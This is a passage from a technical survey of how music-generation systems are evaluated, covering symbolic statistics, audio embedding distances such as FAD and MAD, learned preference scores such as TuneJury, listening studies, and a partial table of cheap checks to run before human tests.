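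*The Jazz Transformer on the Front Line* (Wu and Yang, 2020) measures how steady a piece's rhythm is by dividing each bar into 64 positions and marking those where a note starts. The similarity of two bars is the share of positions at which they agree. Most positions are empty in both bars, so even bars with different rhythms score high. Two bars with four notes each and no starting position in common differ at only 8 of the 64 positions, for a similarity of 0.875. The average for real jazz in the study was 0.86. A sparse piece can therefore score high without having a steady rhythm.

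### The same notes in a different order

"Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" begins C C G G A A G. Two of the seven notes are C, two are A and three are G, so the pitch entropy is −2 × (2/7) log₂(2/7) − (3/7) log₂(3/7), or 1.56 bits. These notes can be arranged in 210 different orders, all with the same pitch histogram and entropy. Few people would recognise the tune in one of these orders, C G A C G A G.

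A transition matrix, which counts how often each pitch class directly follows itself and each of the others, would show that change. In the original, the transitions C–C, C–G, G–G, G–A, A–A and A–G each occur once. In the scrambled version, no note is immediately repeated, and C–G and G–A each occur twice. The average interval also rises from 1.8 semitones to 4.8.

Only one of the other 209 orders, C C G A A G G, has the same transitions as the original. It also has the same average interval. A histogram for each bar would show the difference. In the song's usual rhythm, the first bar of the original contains C C G G, with an entropy of 1 bit, while the first bar of the rearranged version contains C C G A, with an entropy of 1.5 bits.

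Shuffling the bars of a longer piece while keeping each bar intact would not change the average entropy per bar or the rhythmic similarity averaged over all pairs of bars. The transition matrix would change little, since only 31 of the 255 transitions in a 32-bar melody with eight notes to the bar cross a bar line. A search for repeated passages could show that the piece's overall structure was gone, but not if the shuffling moved whole sections. MusicGen's loss had a similar weakness, since it barely changed when researchers shuffled long segments of audio.

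Research on melodic similarity suggests that order matters to listeners too. *How Close to the Theme?* (2026) tests measures of how closely generated game music resembles a given theme. Measures of melody agreed best with listeners' ratings and with the paper's other human standard. It also cites a 2004 study in which Müllensiefen and Frieler compared about 50 melodic measures with experts' ratings. The best ones compared short runs of notes or counted the edits needed to turn one melody into another, and both methods depend on order. But the people in both studies were judging resemblance, so the results do not show which measure would best predict quality.

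### The method of Yang and Lerch

*On the evaluation of generative models in music* (Yang and Lerch, 2018) turned such features into a general procedure for comparing a generator with its corpus. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) calls this procedure the most common framework for symbolic music. The original version takes single-line melodies with a fixed number of bars.

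1. Compute nine features for each training melody and each generated one. Five concern pitch: the number of different pitches, the pitch-class histogram, the transition matrix, the range and the average interval. Four concern rhythm: the number of notes, the average time between their starts, a histogram of note lengths and a transition matrix for note lengths. Compute some of them for each bar as well.
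2. Take one feature at a time and find the distance between every two training melodies. These are the intra-set distances. Then find the distance between every training melody and every generated one. These are the inter-set distances.
3. Turn each collection of distances into a smooth curve by placing a small bell curve on each distance and adding the curves together.
4. Compare the two curves by their KL divergence and by their overlap area, which is the area that lies under both and runs from 0 to 1.

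If the generated melodies have the same distribution as the training melodies, the two curves coincide, so the divergence is 0 and the overlap is 1. Working with distances lets researchers treat a single number, such as a note count, the same way as a matrix with 144 entries.

Yang and Lerch illustrate the method with numbers drawn from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. When the centres of two sets were 2 apart, the overlap was 0.652 and the KL divergence was 0.073. When they were 5 apart, the overlap fell to 0.107 and the divergence rose to 1.971. For the first pair, the exact overlap is 0.64, close to their figure, but the exact divergence is about 0.36 or 0.5, depending on the direction. Yang and Lerch warn that their KL divergence hardly changes when one curve is a shifted copy of the other. An exact KL divergence would change, so the weakness seems to come from how they calculated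 it. They also warn that the overlap can mislead when two curves have similar means but different shapes, and recommend using both numbers.

The divergence and the overlap can both be perfect even when a generator has lost all variety in a feature. Suppose half of the training melodies use five different pitches and half use nine. Two training melodies chosen at random are 0 apart about half of the time and 4 apart the other half. If every generated melody uses five pitches, the distances between generated and training melodies follow the same pattern, so the divergence is 0 and the overlap is 1. The distances among the generated melodies would reveal the loss, because they would all be 0.

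Yang and Lerch also report those distances. They compared two versions of MidiNet, a GAN trained on 526 eight-bar melodies. The second version had an extra training term that pushed it to follow patterns in the corpus more closely. The table gives some of the results for 100 melodies from each source.

| Feature | Mean distance among training melodies | Mean distance among MidiNet 2 melodies | KL divergence, MidiNet 1 | KL divergence, MidiNet 2 | Overlap, MidiNet 1 | Overlap, MidiNet 2 |
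|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 12.36 | 6.09 | 1.058 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.693 |
| Number of pitches | 2.53 | 2.21 | 1.185 | 0.130 | 0.158 | 0.541 |
| Pitch range | 4.73 | 3.01 | 0.502 | 0.453 | 0.164 | 0.400 |
| Pitch-class histogram | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.563 | 0.814 |

The extra term clearly helped, though the table shows that pitch range remained a problem. The near-perfect divergence of 0.009 for the number of notes is misleading, because MidiNet 2's melodies differed from one another only half as much as the training melodies did.

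Yang and Lerch urge readers to treat the method's numbers as an index of variability instead of a quality ranking. They say the method does not attempt to "model the aesthetic perception of music". Generators of the time still broke basic technical rules, and in their view researchers had to solve that problem before turning to aesthetics. They regard human listeners as the ultimate judges.

Yang and Lerch looked for a link between these statistics and listeners' opinions. In an earlier listening test, listeners had rated melodies from MidiNet and from a recurrent network by Google's Magenta project about equally real and pleasing, but found MidiNet's slightly more interesting. MidiNet's melodies had a wider range, 19.6 semitones against 12.7, and more notes. Yang and Lerch suggest that these differences might explain the result, but draw no firm conclusion because the listening test was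 small.

### How later papers use the numbers

Some later papers stay close to the original purpose. *PerceiverS* (2024), which describes a generator of long, expressive pieces, interprets a larger overlap and a smaller divergence as a sign that the generator's output more closely resembles music by people. This is a claim about distributional match, which the numbers can support for the features measured.

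Other papers interpret pitch-class entropy in conflicting ways. *Generating High-quality Symbolic Music Using Fine-grained Discriminators* (2024) treats values closer to those of real music as better. *Anchored Cyclic Generation* (2026) treats higher entropy as greater diversity, while Wu and Yang treat low entropy as a sign of a clear key. Each interpretation makes sense over part of the range, but a piece that repeats one note has the lowest possible entropy and random notes have nearly the highest, so without a reference value, neither higher nor lower entropy means better music. *XMusic* (2025) nevertheless claims "clear advantages" over a rival generator of music for videos on entropy, rhythmic similarity and the share of empty beats.

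*Does Notation Matter?* (2026) uses the same three statistics as *Pianoroll-Event* (notes sounding together, fit to a scale and steadiness of rhythm). It averages the Jensen–Shannon divergences between generated and training pieces and converts the average, J, into a score of 100 × exp(−2J). Identical distributions score 100, and an average divergence of 0.1 gives about 82. According to the paper, the correlation between such measures and perceived quality "remains poorly understood".

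*Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026) compared five automatic metrics with human judgments of music by language models. Only KL divergence correlated significantly with the judgments (−0.73), with closer matches judged better. However, if the five metrics were independent and unrelated to the judgments, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% significance threshold. The best model achieved only 40% accuracy in style, and the paper concludes that existing symbolic metrics fail to capture faithfulness to a style.

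*Discrete Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Symbolic Music Generation* (Plasser, Peter and Widmer, 2023) reports state-of-the-art results for its own generator on the usual statistics, then presents a simple algorithm that can confound the same statistics with "completely spurious, non-musical samples". Like Franca and Tong's nonsense texts, this shows that the scores can fail when someone deliberately exploits them, but not how often they mislead when nobody is trying to.

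Lerch helped design the 2018 method. In a survey, Lerch and colleagues say that common musical descriptors have limited musical meaning, and that evaluations differ so much between studies that comparing results is essentially impossible.

### Jazz without a plan

Several statistics used together can show what is wrong with a generator. Wu and Yang's study is a good example, although its model is six years old. The model is a Transformer with 41 million parameters, trained on the melodies and chords of 409 jazz solos. Wu and Yang added markers for phrases and sections to help it learn musical form.

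In a blind test, 59 people each heard two generated pieces and two real ones, all a minute long. They rated the pieces from 1 to 5 on overall quality, memorability, structure and richness. The real music scored significantly higher on all four, especially on overall quality and structure. To find out why, Wu and Yang compared 50 generated pieces, each 32 bars long, with the training solos.

| Statistic | Generated | Real jazz |
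|---|---|---|
| Pitch entropy within one bar (bits) | 2.20 | 1.94 |
| Pitch entropy within four bars (bits) | 2.91 | 2.87 |
| Rhythmic similarity between bars | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Share of three-chord sequences that are unique | 72.6% | 40.4% |
| Strongest repetition lasting 3–8 seconds | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Strongest repetition lasting 8–15 seconds | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Strongest repetition lasting over 15 seconds | 0.12 | 0.35 |

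The last three rows show how strongly a passage recurs within its piece, on a scale from 0 to 1. If Wu and Yang had measured only the entropy over four bars, the model would have looked almost perfect. The gap is largest for long repetitions, where the model scored about a third as high as real jazz. Even the generated piece rated highest for structure had almost no repetition lasting more than 10 seconds.

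These results agree with the listeners' low ratings for structure, but Wu and Yang left it to future work to test whether the statistics predict the ratings of individual pieces.

The researchers also tested the model's knowledge of jazz by giving it the first eight bars of a held-out solo and four possible continuations, one real and three from other solos. They counted the continuation to which it assigned the highest probability as its answer. The model was right 83% of the time when its training loss was 0.25, but its accuracy dropped sharply when further training brought the loss down to 0.10. Over the same period, the entropy within one bar moved slightly closer to that of real jazz, from 2.20 to 2.17, and the other statistics changed little. A researcher who watched only these statistics could easily have missed the overfitting.

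### What the Bach statistics got right

Fang and colleagues, also in 2020, had an easier task in grading generated chorales, because Bach's chorales form a narrow style with well-known rules and the aim was to resemble them. Their grade separated real chorales from generated ones and also showed where the generator fell short. The generator's rhythms were close to Bach's, with a median distance of 0.26 compared with 0.23 for his own chorales. It did worse on parallel fifths and octaves, where the median was 2.16 compared with 0.

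The grade can also point to faults in a single piece. One generated chorale got a grade of 26.0, about three quarters of which came from parallels and repeated passages. The program found six parallel errors and an alto part that kept repeating the note E through the first three bars. A musician can check these findings against the sheet music, which is impossible with a distance between embeddings.

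Liu and colleagues found that newly generated chorales received better grades as training progressed, so researchers could use the grade to track a model's development separately from its loss. Adding features to the grade could address faults it missed, such as weak metre, but only after a listener had noticed them.

A grade like this matters more when the available listeners are not experts. In the "Bach or Computer" test in *DeepBach* (2016), 1,272 people heard short extracts and said whether Bach or a computer had composed each one. More than half of the DeepBach program's harmonisations got a majority of votes for Bach, and people with more musical expertise were better at telling the difference. Rules about parallels let a computer apply some of that expertise, but only to faults that experts have already described.

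### Deep learning and an older method

In a 2023 listening study, Yin and colleagues examined whether deep learning had improved music generation at all. Developers of neural networks had mostly compared their systems with other neural networks, so Yin and colleagues compared MAIA Markov, which is not a neural network, with three neural networks: Music Transformer, MusicVAE and a coupled recurrent model. All four systems date from 2017 to 2019.

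The listeners rated 20- to 30-second excerpts in two styles, classical string quartets and piano improvisation. Only the quartet test included MAIA Markov, because it could not handle the expressive timing of the piano recordings. The researchers recruited 50 people and kept the answers of the 41 who took long enough to hear the excerpts. Half of those 41 had at least 13 years of musical training. Each listener rated 40 excerpts from 1 to 7 on stylistic success, aesthetic pleasure, repetition, melody, harmony and rhythm, without knowing which system produced them.

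An ordinary significance test that finds no difference between two systems does not show that they are equal, so Yin and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For stylistic success in quartets, the ratings were about 5.6 times as probable if MAIA Markov and Music Transformer were equal as if one was better, which is moderate evidence of equality. The evidence that both beat the coupled recurrent model was overwhelming. On melody, the evidence that MAIA Markov equalled Music Transformer was weak. Music by human composers got higher ratings than any system's on every dimension.

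Before the test, the researchers used Yin's originality report to remove excerpts that copied too much. In the quartet style they had to replace 56% of Music Transformer's excerpts and 44% of MusicVAE's, but none of MAIA Markov's. The ratings therefore cover the networks' more original output.

The quartet networks had only 64 movements to learn from, which probably put them at a disadvantage. The piano test included excerpts that Google published from a Music Transformer trained on more than 10,000 hours of recordings. These got higher ratings on all six dimensions than excerpts from the version that Yin and colleagues trained on 1,276 performances. In the study, deep learning had no clear advantage over the older method on a small corpus, but this is weak evidence about systems trained on far more data or about those of 2026.

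Yin and colleagues also looked at the quartet excerpts rated highest for style. The Haydn excerpt rises to its highest notes around the middle and then falls, which gives it a sense of direction. The MAIA Markov excerpt repeats its first four bars exactly but has no such shape, and the Music Transformer excerpt dips in the middle and becomes harmonically confused. A pitch histogram of the whole Haydn excerpt would not show its rise and fall.

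### Current listening tests

Recent work on symbolic music often includes listening tests, although *MuSpike* (2025) notes that some papers still omit them. For *BEAT* (2026), 32 people heard continuations of about a minute for four-bar openings, including the real continuation. BEAT, which encodes music in equal time steps, got higher ratings than every other method. Among the other methods, one did better on piano music and another on music for several instruments.

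The length of the clips limits what a listening test can detect. In *Beyond File-Level Splits* (2026), 80 listeners, half of them with a stronger musical background, gave 4,800 sets of ratings to 480 excerpts. But each excerpt lasts eight seconds, or 16 beats, so the listeners could not have heard the fault that Wu and Yang found in their jazz model. In *Efficient Long-Sequence Diffusion Modeling for Symbolic Music Generation* (2026), listeners heard clips of about 150 seconds and were asked directly about structure. The paper's model did particularly well on structural clarity and melodic flow. The paper also shows failures, including extreme pitches and chords with far too many notes.

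Comparing the results of different tests is still difficult. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (Silveira, Morais and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 papers on music generation from a leading conference between 2020 and 2025. Only five gave working links to their questionnaires. The researchers collected 284 questions and grouped them by similar wording, which produced six topics: rhythm, melody, audio, composition, structure and lyrics. Harmony did not form a separate topic. The study used no listeners' answers, so the groups describe what researchers ask. New listening tests would be needed to show whether people hear six separate qualities.

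## Distance metrics and listeners' judgments of generated audio

A text-to-music system turns a written prompt into a recording, so researchers have no list of notes to count. Instead, they usually compute the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which applies the FID formula to embeddings of generated and real recordings.

### From enhancing recordings to ranking generators

Kilgour and colleagues devised FAD in 2019 to assess algorithms that enhance music recordings. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* explains that it became the default score for generated music because it needs no matching original for each generated clip and takes little computation. The 2019 paper had also found that FAD tracked people's ratings of distorted music better than the signal-based measures it replaced. But a generator can produce an undistorted recording of an incoherent piece, and ratings of distorted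 music are no evidence of how FAD will score it.

FAD usually uses embeddings from VGGish, a network trained to classify general audio. These embeddings may barely reflect flaws that don't change a sound's category, such as a wrong note on a piano. Inception-v3, the network used to compute FID, may have the same limitation with images.

In 2022, Vinay and Lerch compared distance metrics with listeners' ratings of older audio generators and found no strong correlation. Two larger studies of text-to-music systems in 2025 tried to find out which part of the calculation was at fault.

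### Four ways to spoil music

Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, first tested the metrics on music whose order of quality they already knew. They damaged music in four ways, each at 11 levels, with 5,000 clips of 30 seconds per level:

- For fidelity, they added increasingly loud random noise to pop songs.
- For musicality, they changed the timing and pitch of more and more notes in MIDI files, then turned the files into clean audio.
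- For context, they had the smallest MusicGen model generate music in blocks, with only the previous block to continue from. Shorter blocks produced more abrupt and incoherent changes.
- For diversity, they generated each set of 5,000 clips from fewer and fewer prompts, down to a single one.

A good metric's score should get worse at every level. Huang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for a random one and −1 for a reversed one.

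They paired several distances with six embedding networks. For each pair, they searched for the network layer and the method of combining its values over time that gave the best results. The table shows some of the averages over the six networks.

| Distance | Fidelity | Musicality | Context | Diversity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| MAUVE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
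| Fréchet | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Kernel (MMD) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.23 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Almost every distance metric detected noise, the only kind of damage that similar earlier tests had used. Wrong notes were much harder to detect. The Fréchet distance averaged 0.44 on musicality, and its results varied widely between networks.

The paper gives two averages for FAD. The 0.72 in the table is for the Fréchet formula, averaged over six networks at their best settings. Standard FAD, which uses VGGish, averaged only 0.49, which corresponds to about 41 of the 55 pairs of levels in the right order.

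Huang and colleagues propose the MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD), which applies MAUVE, the cluster-based comparison, to embeddings from MERT, a network trained on unlabeled music recordings. MAD is the negative logarithm of the MAUVE score, so lower is better. It averaged 0.84, which corresponds to about 51 of the 55 pairs.

The headline scores of 0.84 and 0.49 come from different formulas and different networks. Averaged over the same six networks, MAUVE scored only slightly higher than the Fréchet formula, 0.78 to 0.72. Its lead came from musicality and fidelity, while the Fréchet formula had the best result on context. The choice of network mattered at least as much. With MAUVE and recall, embeddings from a medium-sized MusicGen model averaged 0.98 on musicality, compared with 0.75 for MERT, 0.53 for VGGish and 0.51 for CLAP, a network trained to match recordings with captions.

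The MusicGen embeddings did best overall, but Huang and colleagues chose MERT because they did not want to judge generators with another generator. Their choice seems wise, since the context and diversity tests also used music from a MusicGen model, which may have favoured the MusicGen embeddings. They had selected MAD partly for its results on these tests, so they needed separate evidence that it agreed with listeners.

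### Seven generators and 2,520 comparisons

The researchers collected human judgments and released them as MusicPrefs. They gave 2,617 prompts for instrumental music to seven openly available generators and produced ten clips per prompt from each. Paid online listeners then compared 2,520 pairs of clips, 120 for each pair of generators. In each comparison, a listener chose the better clip for fidelity and for musicality, or called a tie. The listeners did not see the prompts, because the metrics being tested do not use them either.

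The table compares the listeners' ranking, which combines their answers to both questions, with the rankings by three distances. All three distances used FMA-Pop, a collection of 4,230 frequently played pop songs, as the reference set.

| Generator | Listeners | FAD with VGGish | FAD with CLAP | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen, large | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| MusicGen, medium | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| MusicGen, small | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
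| MusicLDM | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Stable Audio Open | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Riffusion | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kendall's tau | – | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

Standard FAD put 12 of the 21 pairs of generators in the same order as the listeners did, barely better than guessing. It ranked all three MusicGen models below MusicLDM, Stable Audio Open and AudioLDM 2, while the listeners ranked them above. MAD matched the listeners on 17 pairs. The four mismatches all involve Stable Audio Open, which MAD ranked first and the listeners ranked fifth.

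These results are less certain than they look because they cover only seven generators. A random ranking would match or reverse the listeners' order at least as closely as MAD's did about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). The paper calls the correlation statistically significant, but the p-value is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The listeners' ranking of the generators is also uncertain in its lower half. The paper calculates each generator's strength from all its comparisons. If the strengths have their usual meaning, listeners with a preference would choose fourth-placed MusicLDM over sixth-placed AudioLDM 2 only about 53% of the time. Reversing such a pair lowers a metric's rank correlation as much as reversing a pair with a clear difference.

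Listeners also ranked the models differently for fidelity and musicality, so a single distance metric cannot match both rankings. Stable Audio Open came fourth for fidelity but sixth for musicality, while MusicLDM came sixth for fidelity but third for musicality.

### Twelve generators and five embeddings

*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of systems, including the commercial generators Suno and Udio. Each of the 12 systems generated 500 ten-second instrumental clips from prompts that combined three tags. More than 2,500 people made 15,600 comparisons, which also included real tracks from MTG-Jamendo, an openly licensed collection. In half of the comparisons, listeners chose the clip they preferred, and in the other half they chose the clip that better fitted the tags. They could not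 call a tie.

The researchers calculated the Fréchet distance with five embeddings. Four came from PANN, another audio classifier; EnCodec, a network that compresses audio; and two versions of CLAP, one of them trained with additional music. The table gives rankings and correlations calculated from the researchers' published scores.

| Generator | Listeners' preference | VGGish | EnCodec | PANN | CLAP, general | CLAP, music |
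|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v3.5 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Suno v3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Udio | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Stable Audio 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| MusicGen, large | 5 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Stable Audio 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Riffusion | 7 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| MusicGen, small | 8= | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| MusicGen, medium | 8= | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
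| Mustango | 10 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| AudioLDM 2, music | 11 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| AudioLDM 2, large | 12 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Kendall's tau | – | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

With VGGish embeddings, the distance metric ranked the listeners' favourite system seventh and their second-from-last system fourth. With PANN embeddings, it identified the three commercial systems perfectly but ranked the listeners' least favourite system fourth, and its tau correlation with the listeners' ranking of the other nine systems was about zero. The music version of CLAP matched the listeners' ranking best, although it placed both versions of Stable Audio below all three MusicGen models.

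Grötschla and colleagues point out that Riffusion was rated worse under every embedding than by listeners, and came last under four of the five. The metrics may not be wrong here, because Riffusion's strength was almost equal to that of the small and medium MusicGen models, which makes its seventh place with listeners uncertain. In MusicPrefs, listeners and all three distances ranked it last.

It is harder to explain why the Fréchet distance with CLAP agreed well with these listeners but hardly at all with those of Huang and colleagues. The wider range of quality explains only part of the difference, since tau is still 0.59 without the commercial systems. The studies also used different prompts and reference sets. In one study, AudioLDM 2 was much farther from the reference set than any MusicGen model, while in the other it was closer than two of them.

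The reference set could have obscured differences between the generators in MusicPrefs. FMA-Pop consists of pop songs, many of which presumably have singing, while the generated clips were all instrumental. Part of every distance may therefore have come from the lack of singing. With CLAP, six of the seven generators had distances between 3.88 and 3.99, so small changes could have reordered them. Neither study varied one factor at a time in a way that would settle the question.

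### Which real music?

Many papers have used MusicCaps as the reference set. It contains about 5,500 ten-second YouTube clips captioned by experts, and some captions describe the clip as low quality. Gui and colleagues examined the effect of the choice of reference set in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (2024). According to Huang and colleagues, Gui's team found that this choice could strongly affect a metric's performance. Frechet Audio Distance (FAD) agreed less well with human ratings when the reference set was MusicCaps than when it was FMA-Pop or a small set of professionally produced tracks.

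Expensive data may not be necessary, however. Huang and colleagues repeated their graded tests with 7,846 licensed, high-quality songs instead of the freely available FMA-Pop. MAUVE's average rose from 0.78 to 0.86, while the Fréchet distance's barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.71.

Listeners can prefer generated music even to a respectable collection of real music. In the study by Grötschla and colleagues, they preferred Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio to the real tracks from MTG-Jamendo. A perfect copy of that collection would have had a distance of zero but come fourth in the listeners' ranking. Several of the distance metrics still tracked listeners' preferences because the systems that listeners liked best also happened to be among the closest to the collection.

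These studies support a limited use of distances. A distance can give a useful first ranking of generators, especially when they differ a lot in quality, if the embedding captures musical differences and the reference set resembles what the developer wants. Huang and colleagues do not recommend replacing human evaluation with MAD.

A distance between two collections doesn't measure the quality of an individual song. According to Grötschla and colleagues, Gui's group calculated a version of FAD for single songs, and with some embeddings it correlated well with ratings of quality. But a good song may be far from the average of a varied collection, as a fine harp solo may be from the average of 4,000 pop songs. To choose the better of two takes, a developer needs a score that is related to listeners' opinions of individual clips.

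### Learning the score from ratings

*MuQ-Eval* (Zhu, Chen and Li, March 2026) trains a network to predict listeners' ratings, using MusicEval, a collection of 2,748 clips from 31 text-to-music systems. Five experts had rated each clip from 1 to 5 for its overall musical impression and for how well it matched its prompt. MuQ-Eval passes each clip through MuQ, a network with 310 million parameters that was trained on music without ratings. MuQ stays unchanged while a much smaller network, with about a million parameters, learns to turn its output into predicted ratings.

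On clips kept out of training, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the experts' ratings of musical impression. Averaging the scores for each system raised the correlation to 0.96. Zhu and colleagues tried more elaborate training methods, but none made a meaningful difference.

These figures do not show how accurately MuQ-Eval would score clips from a new generator. In each round of testing, the training and test data both included clips from all 31 systems. The network could therefore have learned what each system sounds like and how highly experts tend to rate it. When another research group later ran MuQ-Eval on a separate set of clips, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.50 with musicality ratings.

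Zhu and colleagues also damaged 114 of the better clips. The score fell for 99% of clips with severe noise and 97% of those with severe MP3 compression, but for only 39% of those with mild noise.

Even severe changes of pitch and tempo had little consistent effect on MuQ-Eval's scores (51% and 58%). Zhu and colleagues consider this a failure to detect damage to musical structure. But this result may be reasonable, because a song is not necessarily worse in another key or at a slightly faster tempo. Changing individual notes, as Huang and colleagues did, would be a fairer test of whether MuQ-Eval can detect mistakes.

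The MuQ-Eval paper suggests that a listener could train a personal version of the metric by rating about 150 songs, since a variant trained on that many clips reached a correlation of 0.76. But each clip's rating was an average from five experts. One person's ratings are probably less consistent, and the paper did not test training on them.

### Choosing the better of two clips

People may use a five-point scale differently from one another, or change their standards during a session. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, avoided this problem by training mainly on choices between two clips. Their score, released in June 2026, uses embeddings from CLAP and MERT. It gives each clip a number s, and the predicted chance that listeners prefer clip A to clip B is

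P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

A lead of one point therefore means a predicted chance of 73%, and equal scores mean 50%.

TuneJury was trained on 17,554 pairs from four sources. About 71% came from the study by Grötschla and colleagues, and the rest came from MusicPrefs, a voting website called Music Arena, and SongEval, a set of songs rated by professional musicians. Judging by the number of pairs from the Grötschla study, TuneJury appears to have learned from both of the study's questions, so half of those answers would be about which clip fitted the tags, not which one people liked.

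On 2,035 held-out pairs, TuneJury agreed with the listener 71% of the time. Its accuracy was 97% for the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps in score and 46% for the tenth with the narrowest, so a very small gap doesn't predict the listener's choice. People don't always agree with each other either. Two of the researchers judged 30 pairs from Music Arena without seeing the votes, and matched 19 and 21 of them. TuneJury's 72% accuracy on 1,340 pairs from the same website is therefore respectable. An earlier score trained on SongEval did slightly better, at 74%.

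In simple tests, white noise scored about −4, far below the average of −0.18 for 20 real recordings, and playing music backwards lowered its score. But a single high tone at 1,760 hertz scored −0.07, better than the average real recording. The training pairs probably didn't include a bare tone, so there was no reason to expect a reliable score for one. A search for high scores might find sounds like this tone, just as the nonsense texts scored well on generative perplexity.

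TuneJury also underrates real music. In a collection with clips from four generators and one set of real recordings, it ranked the generators in the same order as listeners did but put the real music third instead of first. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the training data, which consisted mostly of comparisons between generated clips.

### When new generators arrive

The researchers then tested TuneJury on votes that Music Arena collected after the training data ended. On 799 pairs from February and March 2026, it agreed with listeners only 54% of the time. A rival score's accuracy fell from 73% to 56%. On 397 pairs from April, TuneJury's accuracy recovered to 64%.

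Four of the 11 systems in the first batch were new to TuneJury, and it clearly overrated one of them, ACE-Step. It scored ACE-Step higher in 74% of the comparisons where listeners preferred the other clip. But unfamiliar systems cannot explain all of the drop in accuracy. MusicGen's medium model was in TuneJury's training data, yet TuneJury scored it lower in 84% of the comparisons where listeners preferred it. The choices may also have become harder, since more than a third of the April votes were ties or declared both clips bad. The 54% accuracy therefore does not cover new systems alone, and the paper does not report a separate figure for them.

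Kim and colleagues propose a correction that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each generator, estimated from a small number of new votes. With 100 votes, the correction raised accuracy on the February and March pairs by about five percentage points. But amounts estimated from 30 earlier votes reduced the April accuracy from 64% to 61%, so a developer would need new votes for each new group of systems.

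### Optimising for TuneJury

Kim and colleagues also tested using the score to improve a generator. The mildest method leaves the generator unchanged, produces up to 32 clips for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Adding candidates cannot lower the highest score, so the increases they report are unsurprising. The distances to real music conflicted. For the medium MusicGen model, choosing from 32 clips instead of taking the first one improved the Fréchet distance with CLAP from 0.41 to 0.37 but worsened it with MERT from 3.9 to 4.6. Each figure comes from only 100 clips, too few for a reliable Fréchet distance.

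A second method searches for better starting noise. Two of the generators, TangoFlux and a small version of Stable Audio Open, turn random noise into music in eight steps. The researchers calculated how changing the noise would change TuneJury's score and adjusted the noise five times for each clip.

In the third method, the researchers produced 900 clips with FluxAudio-S, kept the 90 with the highest scores and trained the model further on those. They did this once with small adjustments to the model and once with adjustments ten times larger. They also repeated the procedure three times with the small adjustments.

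| Generator and method | TuneJury score, before and after | MAD, before and after (lower is closer to real music) |
|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux, better noise | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 |
| Stable Audio Open Small, better noise | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 |
| FluxAudio-S, small adjustments | −0.26 → −0.10 | 1.76 → 2.05 |
| FluxAudio-S, large adjustments | −0.26 → 0.15 | 1.76 → 2.43 |
| FluxAudio-S, small adjustments, three rounds | −0.26 → −0.43 | 1.76 → 2.74 |

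TangoFlux, which had the lowest initial score, improved on both TuneJury and MAD. Stable Audio Open Small scored higher on TuneJury, but its output moved further from real music. This result is uncertain because it comes from 30 prompts, and the researchers warn that the direction of the MAD change depends on the software version. In the single rounds of retraining, FluxAudio-S also scored higher on TuneJury while moving further from real music. Its match with the prompts, as measured by CLAP, improved slightly.

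Kim and colleagues interpret the opposite movements as a form of Goodhart's law. They could be right, but MAD is itself a proxy, and the clips could have become less like the reference recordings while becoming more enjoyable. These figures also come from sets of 100 clips or fewer, whereas Huang and colleagues tested MAD on sets of at least 625.

The three rounds of retraining failed in a different way. The generator's TuneJury score ended lower than it had started, whereas a generator that had learned to exploit TuneJury should have kept a high score. The researchers suggest that each round trained the model on a narrower selection of its own output, with nothing to restore the lost variety.

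The paper counts the conflict between the two measures as evidence that TuneJury reflects real preferences, since random noise would not produce so consistent a pattern. But the pattern shows only that the score isn't random. A score that simply rewarded guitars could also rise steadily while the music moved away from the reference set. Nobody asked listeners to compare the clips from before and after optimisation, which would show whether the higher scores meant better music.

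## Checks that tell match from competence

Before paying for a listening test, researchers can use cheaper checks to rule out particular ways a good score might mislead. The table lists these checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so a developer who finds a clear failure can stop there. Naive generators and graded damage test the score itself, and the other five checks test the generator.

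| Check | What a good result rules out | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score some naive generators, such as one that shuffles notes | A score that this kind of nonsense can pass | Minutes of computing | Another kind of nonsense may still pass |
| 2. Damage real pieces step by step | A score that ignores this kind of damage | Hours of computing | Generators may make different mistakes |
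| 3. Repeat the measurement with an embedding network kept out of training and selection | A gain specific to one network | A second set of embeddings | Networks can miss the same flaws, and a network that developers consult often is no longer held out |
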